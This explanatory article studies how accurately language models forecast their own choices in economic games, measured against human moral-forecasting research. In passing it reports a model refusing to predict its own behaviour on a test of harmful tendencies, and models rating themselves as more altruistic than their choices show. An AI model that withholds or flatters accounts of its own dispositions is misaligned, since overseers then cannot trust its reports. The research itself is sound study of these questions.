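# How accurately language models forecast their own choices in moral and economic games

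## What is a self-forecast, and how is its accuracy measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities that it computes from the preceding text. People now use these models to negotiate, inform lending decisions and advise households on saving, and they would like to know beforehand how a model will behave. The standard way to find out is to test the model, but tests cover only a small fraction of the situations it may meet, as Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves*. Describing a situation to the model and asking what it would do takes much less work. A self-forecast is the model's answer to that question, given before the choice or separately from it. The model's conduct is what it does when it is placed in the situation and its answer counts as the move.

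Some small games from economics suit this comparison well because both the move and the forecast are numbers.

### Three tasks

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 100 units of money to divide with an anonymous recipient. A purely selfish player keeps everything, so economists usually treat the size of the gift as a measure of altruism. The model gave away 46.4 percent on average, compared with about 28 percent for people.

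In the trust game, the first player has $10 and chooses how much of it to send to the second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the original experiment in 1995. If both players cared only about their own money, the second would return nothing and the first, foreseeing this, would send nothing. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, $5.16 on average across all 32, and got back $4.56. The game therefore has two choices to forecast, how much to send and how much to return. The first player may give out of kindness or in hope of a return. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, separated these motives by adding a dictator game that also tripled the gift,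 so the two games differed only in whether the recipient could repay. GPT-4, now an old model, sent $6.9 when repayment was possible and $6.3 when it was not.

An honesty task is one in which lying or cheating pays. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) describes a version in which students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but a fair die shows each face a sixth of the time, so a surplus of high-paying reports is evidence that some students lied. About 39 percent of the students seem to have been honest, about 20 percent lied to the full extent, and roughly another 20 percent lied without claiming the maximum. A language model has no die, so the task has to be adapted. The experimenter can write the roll into the prompt, which makes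 every lie visible, or let the model make up its own roll. In the second case, lying can only be inferred from the distribution of many reports, and a lopsided distribution may come from a poor imitation of a die as easily as from lying.

### What it means to play for nothing

Language models can't be paid, so the rewards in these games are imaginary. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) recommend describing the payoffs in the prompt as one would for people, though they conjecture that models would behave much the same without them. When they removed the imaginary rewards from budgeting tasks, it had no substantial effect on how consistently models chose, but this doesn't show whether it would affect generosity. A model plays by reading the rules and writing a number. For example, in the trust game prompt that Mannekote, Davies and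 colleagues (2025) used for *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, the model had to end with a sentence stating how many dollars it would give.

When a model acts as someone's agent, its written output is the decision, so its move in a game can count as conduct even though it is only text. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, accordingly treat the single piece of text that names an option as the model's revealed choice. One might still object that the forecast and the move are just answers to two similar questions, and that neither is conduct. This objection should be taken seriously, because the two conditions differ only in the text of the prompt.

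Models play these games without pay, so a gap between a model's forecast and its choice cannot come from real money being at stake in only one of them. With people, this might account for some of the gap, since forecasting a gift costs nothing and giving it costs money, but it is unclear how much. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) lists several experiments in which real money made people more selfish and others in which it made no difference. The later journal version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), tested 1,195 people and found that unpaid choices clustered more tightly around the even split than paid ones.

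### Five statements that studies mix up

A self-forecast is a model's prediction of its own choice in a specific situation. For example, a model about to play a dictator game over $10 might be asked how much it would give. Its answer is a dollar amount, so we can check whether it was right by comparing it with the amount the model then gives.

"How generous are you, from 1 to 7?" asks for a trait self-report, which names no particular choice. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate themselves on 15 such items and then make 17 either-or choices between a selfish and an unselfish option. The average rating was 5.65, which Andric rescaled to 77.5 percent; the models took the unselfish option 65.6 percent of the time. Andric calls the difference, 11.9 points, the Calibration Gap:

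Calibration Gap = rescaled self-report − measured behavior

The gap between the models' self-ratings and their choices is not necessarily a forecasting error, because a self-rating of 5.65 doesn't correspond to any particular share of unselfish choices. A more demanding set of choices would have widened the gap even if the ratings had stayed the same. Andric also concedes that framing the choices as advice to a friend changes what they measure. Such a comparison can still show whether the models that rate themselves highest also choose most generously, but the size of the gap is much harder to interpret.

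An answer to "How much should one give?" is a moral judgment, not a self-forecast. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) collects such judgments from people about what is proper in the dictator game when a human or a model splits the money. If a model says $5 is the proper gift and then gives $2, it has fallen short of its own standard, but this is not a forecasting error because the model never predicted what it would give.

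A promise is harder to separate from a forecast, because the words can be identical. If a model tells the other player "I will give you $5", comparing that statement with the amount it gives shows whether it keeps its word. The promise also changes the situation: the other player may rely on it, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite several experiments in which people kept promises at a cost to themselves. A player may therefore act differently after making a promise than the same player would have without making one.

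Finally, a model can report its choice after the game, when asked "How much did you give?" This answer is also in dollars and can be false. But if the record of the game is still in the conversation, the model only has to read it. A wrong answer then suggests that the model was dishonest or misread the record, and isn't evidence of how well it forecasts.

Of the five, only the self-forecast tests a model's foresight when compared directly with what the model does. Researchers also make their own predictions of models' behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a mathematical description of a model's preferences to its answers to questions, then uses that description to predict how the model will play. The models earned more for themselves in the games than the fitted preferences implied. This result bears on whether answers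 and moves express the same preferences, but it doesn't measure self-forecasting because no model was asked to predict its own choices.

### What a sound comparison requires

Forecast and choice belong in separate conversations. A model computes each word from all the preceding text in the conversation, so a forecast left there can influence the choice it was meant to predict. Mannekote and colleagues had models state how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount a role-played character sends in the trust game, then put those statements back into the prompt before play. The rank correlation between statement and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to zero in Gemma 2 27B. The effect is evidently unpredictable, which is a reason to keep forecasts out of the prompt altogether.

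The two prompts should also describe the same situation and use the same answer scale. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free numerical answer with a list of options, choices changed significantly in 11 of 20 pairings of model and game role. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that five commercial models cooperated at different rates when the same game was written in different payoff units, a change with no strategic importance. If a study collects the forecast as a percentage but the move from a menu of dollar amounts, formatting alone could produce a gap between the two.

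Then there is chance. Buchanan and Foster write the probability that a model picks option i as

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the score the model computes for that option, the sum runs over everything the model could write next, and τ, the "temperature", is a setting that controls how much randomness enters. Near zero the model almost always writes the top-scoring answer; at higher settings the others get their turn. One move is therefore one draw. Wang and colleagues count each prompt to a model with a fresh memory as one observation, and collected 100 valid answers for each role in each game. Some models hardly needed it: GPT-4o gave exactly half in the dictator game every time, while the choices of Llama-3.1-8B were spread almost as widely as those of people. For a model that gives $0 half the time and $5 the other half, a forecast of $2.50 is exactly right about the average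 and wrong about every single game, so the question has to make clear which of the two it wants.

Studies should also count refusals. Blandfort and Pawar report that Claude Sonnet 5 refused outright to predict its own behavior on a test of harmful tendencies when run without step-by-step reasoning, but answered the same question with reasoning switched on. A study that drops refusals without reporting them may be leaving out the situations in which a candid forecast would have made the model look worst.

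The last requirement is a comparison forecast that does not use the model's own answers. If nearly every model splits the money evenly, a model can correctly forecast "$5 out of $10" without any information specific to itself. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses expectations drawn from models' own answers to predict how much models return in the trust game. It compares this prediction with one that treats every level of trustworthiness as equally likely and another based on pooled results from human players. Blandfort and Pawar's controls include the average behavior of other models.

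### Three measures of accuracy

Number the situations from 1 to n. Let fᵢ be the forecast for situation i and cᵢ the conduct there, averaged over repeated runs. Signed bias is the average of forecast minus conduct:

signed bias = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)

Bias shows the direction of error. Whether a positive bias flatters the model depends on the task. A forecast is flattering if it predicts larger gifts than the model gives, which is a positive bias, or fewer lies than it tells, which is a negative bias. An idealizing bias is an error towards the more admirable choice, whether positive or negative.

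Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, whatever its direction:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − cᵢ|

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank the situations by what the model then does in them. The usual measure is the correlation

r = Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ (cᵢ − c̄)²]

where f̄ and c̄ are the averages of forecast and conduct. It runs from −1, a perfectly reversed pattern, to 1, a perfect match up to a shift or a change of scale. Some studies correlate the ranks instead of the amounts.

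An invented example shows how far these can differ. Three models each play three $10 dictator games that differ only in the recipient. Each model gives $4 in the first game and $3 in the other two.

| | Forecasts | Signed bias | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $5, $4, $4 | +$1.00 | $1.00 | 1 |
| Model B | $3, $3, $4 | $0 | $0.67 | −0.5 |
| Model C | $3, $3, $3 | −$0.33 | $0.33 | undefined |

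Model A's forecasts of what it will give are always $1 too high, but they correctly predict which recipient gets the most. Model B's forecasts have no bias, because its errors of −$1 and +$1 cancel, and their typical error is smaller than A's, but they predict the wrong recipient. B's forecasts are therefore better for estimating how much money the model will give away in total, while A's are better for finding where the model is most generous. Someone who had watched A play a few times could also subtract $1 from its forecasts to make them perfect, whereas no fixed correction would repair B's. I think which model is more accurate depends on what the forecast is for.

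People's self-forecasts can also be far off on the overall rate of a behavior, yet predict who will do it about as well as peers' forecasts. In a voting study that Dunning (2013) recounts in *The paradox of knowing*, 90 percent of students said they would vote, peers who knew a few facts about them expected 67 percent to, and 61 percent did. But in one such study, self-forecasts and peer forecasts correlated about equally with actual voting, at 0.51 and 0.48.

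Model C has the smallest error in the table, but its forecast is the same for all three games, so it doesn't show how they differ. The correlation between a constant forecast and actual behavior is undefined (zero divided by zero), and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero. In their tests, Llama-3.3-70B forecast that it would abandon a correct answer under user pushback 0 percent of the time in every academic subject, although its actual rate varied by subject. The correlation is also undefined when the behavior is constant. If a model always gives exactly half, its forecasts can be scored only on how close they are to the actual amount. Noise in the behavior also limits the correlation, so careful studies estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach. Stakes should be equal across the games, or gifts should be expressed as shares of the stake. Otherwise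 a model can get a high correlation just by forecasting a bigger gift out of $100 than out of $10.

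## How well do people forecast their own moral conduct?

Psychologists tested people's forecasts of their own good behavior long before anyone tried this with language models. Most people believe they are kinder and more generous than their peers. They can't all be right, but they may be thinking too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. To find out which, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, then at Cornell University, also looked at what people do. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) reports four studies in which people consistently overestimated their own generosity and forecast that of others much more accurately.

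### Flowers, cooperation and donations

The best-known study used Daffodil Days, a four-day campus flower sale for the American Cancer Society. According to Carey (2009) in the New York Times, 251 students forecast whether they would buy at least one daffodil and what share of their peers would. Five weeks later, the researchers found out whether the students had bought any.

Another study used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to betray the other. Each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In a third study, students forecast how much of their $5 participation fee they would give to charity, much like a dictator game with a charity as the recipient.

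| Task | Forecast for self | Forecast for peers | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donating from a $5 fee | about $2.44 | about $1.80 | $1.53 |

The forecasts of flower-buying, cooperation and donations are all true self-forecasts because each names a particular act. The students overestimated their own flower-buying by 40 percentage points and their own cooperation by 23. They also overestimated their peers, by 13 and 3 points respectively, so they were not cynical about other people. The donation figures deserve less weight. *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001) gives the self-forecast only as roughly half the fee. It also reports that students gave $19.89 in total, which at $1.53 each implies 13 donors, and would have given $31.72 had they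 kept to their forecasts.

### Base rates for others, intentions for oneself

A base rate is the share of a population that does something, such as the 43 percent of students who bought a daffodil. In two further studies in the 2000 paper, Epley and Dunning found that people readily use base rates to forecast others but are unwilling to use them to forecast themselves. They think this partly explains the difference in accuracy.

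Most people have good intentions but fewer act on them, so forecasts based on intentions come out too high. A student predicting whether she will buy a flower at a charity stall consults her intention to buy one, but when she predicts what her classmates will do, she may remember that plenty of people walk past. Epley told Carey that people simulate the situation in their heads and that "our simulations are guided by our intentions". Dunning describes the same habit in students, who gave too much weight to their target score when forecasting their own exam results but relied on past scores when forecasting another person's.

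If this account is right, people should also miss the effect of circumstances on themselves. Dunning and Emily Balcetis tested this with a research assistant who spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students said they would be about 90 percent likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72 percent of other students to help when alone and 50 percent in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50 percent helped when alone and 23 percent in a group. The students' forecasts for others were far too high in both situations, but the 22-point drop they predicted in a group was close to the actual 27. They predicted no drop for themselves. *The Psychologist* describes companion studies that varied students' mood before a request for a donation and their anonymity on a self-marked quiz. In these studies too, students allowed for circumstances only when forecasting others'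 behavior.

People can also expect a morally relevant circumstance to affect their choice when it doesn't. In another Cornell experiment, students could do a long, unpleasant task themselves or take an easier one and leave the unpleasant one to someone else, who was either another student or a 10-year-old girl. Many predicted that they would do the unpleasant task themselves, especially when the other person was the girl. Most students who faced the real choice took the easier task, and they were just as likely to leave the unpleasant one to the girl as to the other student.

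### Better discrimination, worse bias

Self-knowledge is still useful because people's intentions help distinguish those who will act from those who won't. A forecast based only on the base rate is the same for everybody, so it is about right on average but cannot make that distinction. Suppose 90 out of 100 students say they will vote and 60 do, all of them among the 90. The forecasts overstate turnout by 30 percentage points, but every "no" and two out of three "yes" answers are correct. Epley and Dunning examined this trade-off in a second paper, *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction* (2006), whose subtitle summarizes the finding: "Enhanced discrimination but exacerbated bias".

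How much self-knowledge improves discrimination depends on what the other forecaster knows. In the voting research described earlier, peers who knew just five facts about a student predicted whether that student would vote almost as well as the student did. Peers with a few such facts also overestimated turnout much less than students did. These two results may come from different studies, so they are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a few relevant facts give a forecaster most of the benefit of self-knowledge with little of the bias.

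People who know the forecaster well can be more accurate still. According to Dunning, roommates and parents predict how long a student's romance will last more accurately than the student does. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposes that people are generally better judges of their own inner states, such as anxiety, while those who know them well are better judges of their visible behavior. On this view, people can know their own feelings better than anyone else does and still have no advantage in forecasting what they will do.

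A language model would show the equivalent pattern if its self-forecasts ranked situations more accurately than an outsider's forecasts but overstated how well it would behave. The peers in these studies were students like the forecaster, so the closest equivalent of a peer forecast is a generic-agent forecast, in which the model answers the same question about capable AI agents in general. A model's forecast of people is a looser match because people are a different kind of agent.

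### Imagined money and imagined pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) raised the stakes above the price of a daffodil and had participants choose between keeping money and sparing another person pain. Each participant in Cambridge received £20 and played 20 rounds. In each round they could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another volunteer, and spending the full pound prevented it. Afterwards they could multiply the money they had left by a random number between one and ten, for a maximum of £200. They watched the shocks on a video feed that they believed was live but was actually a recording.

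The 20 people who did this for real kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 read a short description and said what they would do, keeping an average of £1.53. Only 7 percent of the readers said they would keep any money, while all the real players did. The readers' answers come close to self-forecasts, although the study reports them as hypothetical choices. Because different people answered and acted, the comparison can show bias but not discrimination, meaning whether people who predict they will keep more actually do.

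The two groups also faced different questions. The readers chose once between spending the money to stop all the shocks and keeping it, while the players set an amount 20 times, which makes it easy to hold back a few pence each time. This difference can explain only part of the gap at most. FeldmanHall and colleagues later tested three more imaginary versions: a longer written description, the 20 rounds on a computer, and the 20 rounds after meeting the other volunteer and feeling a sample shock. People kept more money with each step towards realism, even between the last two versions, which had the same format. In the most realistic version, 15 people with no real money at stake kept about as much as those playing for real.

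So most of the gap seems to have come from the sparse description rather than the lack of real money. This is relevant to models, whose rewards are always imaginary. A model may forecast badly from a two-line summary of a game because the summary leaves out details that will influence its choice.

People also misjudged others in this task. The researchers asked 88 people whether future participants would inflict more or less harm when the task was real. Although 74 percent expected less, participants inflicted more.

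Imagined and real choices can differ even when the chooser has nothing to gain. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes an experiment in which participants could let five mice receive a shock or divert it to a single mouse. The shocks were fake, but participants in the laboratory did not know that. People who only imagined the situation were twice as likely as those in the laboratory to let the five mice be shocked. This difference does not show an idealizing bias, because neither option is plainly more admirable.

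The researchers also found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did in the laboratory, a failure of discrimination. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the wider evidence as mixed. It attributes this partly to the many studies that recorded only one answer and one act per person, since such noisy measures can hide a real relationship.

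### Cheating less than forecast

People can overestimate how much they would cheat. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave University of Toronto students 15 tedious sums and offered them $5 for getting at least 10 right. The experimenter told them that, because of a software glitch, pressing the space bar would reveal the answer. The students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. They cheated on 0.96 problems on average. A second group saw the same problems, said for each whether they would look up the answer, and predicted that they would cheat on an average of 4.82.

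The researchers attribute this to emotion. Body sensors showed that students facing the real temptation were more physiologically aroused than those imagining it, and students with stronger reactions tended to cheat less. On this account, people who only imagine the test don't feel the unease that would stop them from cheating. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould add that in other situations feelings may undermine good behavior, which would reconcile their result with Epley and Dunning's. That is possible, but an explanation that allows for errors in either direction is hard to refute unless it also predicts which feelings a situation will produce.

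The original comparison involved only 39 students. *Revisiting the moral forecasting error* (Bø and Sjåstad, 2024) repeated it online in two much larger experiments, with 1,839 people in Canada and 1,381 in the United States. Forecast cheating again exceeded actual cheating, by 0.69 and 0.72 standard deviations (the original gap was 0.98). An intervention designed to correct the forecasts had practically no effect. But the gap between forecast and actual cheating disappeared in the "mind game", in which only the player knows whether a report is true. The error is therefore well supported for the arithmetic test, but there is little reason yet to expect it in every honesty task.

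People's errors can't all be explained by a tendency to overestimate how often they will act. That tendency could explain the flower and arithmetic results, since buying a flower and pressing the space bar to cheat are both actions, while honesty in the arithmetic test only requires leaving the key alone. But in the mouse experiment, people who imagined the choice were less likely to act than those who faced it.

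### Are forecasts about other people really better?

Participants in both of Bø and Sjåstad's experiments expected others to cheat much more than they would themselves. This was true even in the arithmetic test, where they overestimated their own cheating. Their forecasts for others in that test were therefore even less accurate than their self-forecasts, whereas in the daffodil study the forecasts for others were more accurate.

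A simple explanation is that people assume others are fairly selfish. That assumption is roughly right for donations but too harsh for cheating, so an accurate forecast of peers in one task need not reflect much insight into human nature. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* gives this explanation some support. Its two preregistered replications, with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, confirmed an earlier finding that people exaggerate how far self-interest shapes what others think and intend to do. However, the replications compared people's estimates with others' stated intentions. People often behave worse than they intend to, so the estimates might seem less cynical if compared with actual conduct. Nadav Klein and Epley suggest a refinement in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*: people may see themselves mainly as less evil than others, rather than as more virtuous.

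The idealizing bias varies between groups. Dunning describes a study at a summer school on Mallorca, where children forecast how many candies they would give to other children and were asked to give the candies a week later. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had forecast, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave as many as they had forecast. Both groups predicted their peers' giving accurately. Most of these studies of giving and helping come from Dunning and his collaborators, so independent replications would be more informative than more studies from the same researchers.

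Experience also seems to help. Carey reports that the holier-than-thou effect shrinks quickly once people have been in the situation they are judging. A language model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones can't learn from its past choices this way unless its training or prompt includes a record of them.

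## Do models give and trust as much as they say they will?

Epley and Dunning's donation study would be easy to repeat with a language model. An experimenter could ask how much of $10 the model would give to a stranger, then open a new conversation, let the model divide the $10 and compare the two amounts. A short search of research preprints turned up no study of this kind. Researchers have run many dictator games with models, but they usually record only the gift. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, describes a dictator game with every whole-dollar pot from $5 to $15 and several wordings of the instructions. Its main outcomes are the average gift and the average share of the pot, which it uses to find out whether sadness makes models more generous. (In models that reason before answering, it did.)

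Adding a self-forecast to that experiment would take one more question per pot. Pots with an odd number of dollars would be the most useful, because many models split money evenly, which is easy to foresee, and $7 has no even split in whole dollars. A model that forecasts a gift of $4 and then gives $3 has overestimated its generosity by $1, and consistent errors in that direction would be evidence of an idealizing bias.

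The existing evidence is indirect. Models rate themselves as more altruistic than their choices seem to justify, but these ratings aren't forecasts. Models have also forecast their own moves in a trust game, but only while playing fictional characters, and the published results give the size of the errors but not their direction.

### Ratings of altruism, choices about giving

The main study on giving is Andric's December 2025 comparison of trait self-reports and choices in 24 models. Most of its 15 self-rating statements concern the advice the model gives. For example, one states that the model often mentions donating as an option when users are deciding how to spend spare money. Three statements are reversed, so agreeing with them counts as selfish.

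In one of the 17 either-or scenarios, a friend has $100 and can keep or donate all of it. In another, the choice is between spending a free Saturday relaxing and spending it helping a neighbor move. Other scenarios involve a rival for a promotion, a drowning stranger and an anonymous split of $10, with either $10 for one person and nothing for the other or $5 each. Every model was supposed to answer each scenario three times, with only the letter A or B. Andric had first tried including a balanced option, and every model chose it every time. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that forced either-or questions mix a model's preferences with other influences, but with the balanced option this study would have had no differences to measure.

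Andric's claimed altruism of 77.5 percent comes from stretching the seven-point scale so that 1 becomes 0 percent and 7 becomes 100 percent:

(5.65 − 1) / 6 = 0.775

The formula treats a model's average rating on the 1-to-7 scale as a prediction of how often it will choose unselfishly. A model that makes 65.6 percent unselfish choices, the average in the study, therefore counts as accurate only if its average rating is 1 + 6 × 0.656, or about 4.94. The gap of 11.9 percentage points equals about 0.7 of a point on the original scale. If a model gives a 6 to every unselfish statement and a 2 to every selfish one, the formula treats this as a prediction of 83 percent unselfish choices.

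With only 17 scenarios, the average also depends heavily on which ones Andric chose. If two of them drew selfish answers from every model, replacing them with two that drew only unselfish answers would have raised the average by 2/17, or 11.8 points, almost the whole gap. Some scenarios are doubtful measures of selfishness. Advising a friend to wait for help instead of swimming out to a drowning stranger lowers a model's altruism score, but it may just be sensible safety advice.

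The choices are framed as advice to a friend, and most of the self-rating is about advice too, so the two halves of the study match each other better than either matches a dictator game. But the result is mainly about whether models recommend generosity as strongly as they say they do, because a model that tells a friend to donate $100 gives up nothing itself, even hypothetically.

The average also hides large differences between models. Andric calculated the gaps below before rounding.

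| Model | Self-rating, rescaled | Unselfish choices | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% | +33.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 78.5% | 47.9% | +30.6 |
| Mistral Large | 92.2% | 72.9% | +19.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 72.9% | +4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% | −17.3 |

Eighteen of the 24 models, or 75 percent, rated themselves more than five points above their choices. Five were within five points, and only Llama 3.1 8B was more than five points below. The paper's calibration table counts one model as underconfident, which can only be Llama 3.1 8B, but a later list puts it under "well-calibrated" with its gap of −17 printed beside it. Andric's proposed thresholds class a gap of more than 15 points in either direction as severe. The error doesn't affect the averages, but it counts a large underestimate as an accurate forecast.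 Llama 3.1 8B also gave away almost half of its money in the dictator game that Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran, so its low self-rating is a poor guide to its choices there too.

The correlation between self-ratings and unselfish choices, which doesn't depend on how Andric rescaled the ratings, was 0.36. This is not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66). With only 24 models, we can't tell whether the ratings are useless or fairly good for distinguishing generous models from selfish ones.

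Some answers also seem to be missing from the published results. Three rounds of 17 scenarios should give 51 answers per model, but 20 of the 24 published rates match a whole number of choices out of 48 and don't match any whole number out of 51, as if one scenario were missing from each round. The rate for gpt-oss-120b, 48.4 percent, matches 15 out of 31. If the missing answers were refusals, they may have come from the scenarios that were hardest for the models, and leaving them out could have raised or lowered the average.

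Andric recommends that future evaluations ask models to predict their own behavior in the domain being tested, which would be a self-forecast. The 75 percent figure is better read as the share of models whose self-descriptions sound more altruistic than their advice under one scoring rule.

### Forecasting moves in a trust game

Mannekote and colleagues came closer to a true self-forecast in July 2025. They had three open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, each role-play a fictional person as the first player in a trust game. The game lasted six rounds, with a fresh $10 in each. The second player followed a fixed rule, returning $1, $3 or $5 per round, depending on the condition, or everything it had received if that was less. Because the partner's behavior was fixed, the model had only its own play to forecast.

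The model forecast how much it would send in a given round from a prompt that described the character, the game and the partner's rule. It chose the actual transfer in response to a separate prompt that gave the character, the rules and the history of earlier rounds. The model was forecasting its own behavior, but in the role of a character, and it might predict its own habits well and still misjudge how it will portray someone else.

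One published example concerns a 25-year-old Catholic man from Arkansas with very little money. These are the amounts the model forecast it would send while playing him:

| Partner returns at most | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | $3 | $3 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 | $0 | $3 | $3 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

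No obvious motive fits these forecasts. A player who cares only about money has nothing to gain from the first partner, and should send $1 to the second (which brings back $3) and $2 to the third (which brings back $5). A player who rewards generosity should also send the most to the third. But the model forecast the same transfers to the most generous partner as to the least generous. Its explanations don't make sense either. In the first round against the $1 partner, it justified its forecast by how consistently the partner had returned money, before anyone had made a move. If a model's forecast depends on reasoning this loose, the model probably wouldn't reach the same number again during play.

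The forecasts' average absolute error rose with the round number in seven of the nine combinations of model and partner. In the other two, Llama 3.1 8B with the $3 and $5 partners, the error stayed flat or fell slightly.

Mannekote and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates over the longer horizon. This can't be uncertainty about the partner, because the forecasting prompt disclosed the partner's rule. The prompt for the actual play shows only the history of the game, so in round one the model had less information about the partner than it had when forecasting. But each round reveals more of the rule, so if this difference were the main problem, the error should have shrunk as the game went on. A more likely cause is that the prompt during play includes the model's own earlier transfers, which the model can repeat or react to, while the forecasting prompt does not. People in FeldmanHall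 and colleagues' experiment also predicted badly from a description that left out most of what they would later face.

The published errors give the size of each miss but not its direction, so it remains unknown whether the models overstate how trusting they will be. Anyone with the raw data could quickly calculate the signed bias.

Even the direction of a gap between forecast and choice would need interpretation. Sending $8 to a stranger can show admirable trust, but it is closer to gullibility when that person is known to return $1. The second player's choice is a better test of character, because returning money means repaying trust at one's own expense. In this study a fixed rule determined how much the second player returned, so the models never had to forecast whether they would repay anyone.

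Without comparing the models' errors with those of simple rules, it is also unclear how much their forecasts improve on such rules. In a $10 game, a guess of $5 can never be off by more than $5, and repeating the previous round's transfer may do much better. Mannekote and colleagues expect that models trained to reason at length might be more consistent. The three models they tested predate such training, and the models now in use are much more capable.

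### What happens when a model reads its own beliefs

The same researchers asked the models which kinds of people would send more in the trust game, such as the young or the old. The answers are beliefs about groups of characters, not forecasts of a particular move. When the models had to answer in dollars, they predicted that such traits would matter much more than they did in the models' role-played transfers. In one sample answer, extremely liberal players send $6.50 on average and extremely conservative ones $3.50.

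Putting these beliefs back into the prompt before play made both Llama models more consistent and Gemma less so. The prompt also told the models to follow the listed correlations when deciding, so some of the improvement may come from following that instruction. However, the correlation between the list and Llama 3.1 8B's play was 1.00 when the list was the model's own ranking and −0.14 when the researchers slightly reshuffled it. If the model had only been following the instruction, it should have matched both lists about equally well.

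This contrast is weak evidence. For a trait with two values, such as US citizenship, the rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, and several other traits have only three or four values, so a few reversals can change the summary figure a lot. Mannekote and colleagues also tried this only with beliefs about groups. They did not test whether a model given its own forecast of sending $3 in round four then sends $3.

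### Broad traits and specific intentions

Several larger studies compare self-reports with behavior outside economic games. None includes a task in which the model gives away its own money, but they help explain why self-ratings might fail. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires, then tested them for behaviors such as risk-taking in a card game, stereotyping and giving in to a user's opinion. About 24 percent of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

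Chance alone would make about 5 percent of the links significant at the usual threshold, so 24 percent suggests that the ratings carry some information about behavior. But they can't be interpreted as a person's ratings would be. If a model rates itself as agreeable, we can't infer that it will give in to users more often. When Han and colleagues instructed models to adopt an agreeable personality, the models rated themselves as far more agreeable, but their tendency to give in to users hardly changed.

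Values questionnaires are little better at predicting choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models and 47 people rate how much they identified with ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. Both groups then chose between actions in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit, where each action expressed a different value. The correlation between ratings and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models' self-knowledge therefore looks poor, but only slightly worse than people's.

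In the same study, the models' choices correlated at 0.99 with the average choices of the human participants. People's choices were a far better predictor of the models' choices than the models' own ratings, which correlated at only 0.32. The most likely reason is that the dilemmas make some actions attractive to nearly everyone, whatever they say they value. The low correlation may therefore come mostly from the mismatch between an abstract questionnaire and concrete dilemmas. The models also chose almost identically to one another, so there were hardly any differences in their choices for the ratings to predict.

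Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reduced this mismatch by turning questionnaire items into statements about advice, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone try to see that person's side. For each statement, they wrote scenarios with one action that fits it and one that goes against it. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would show more of a given trait.

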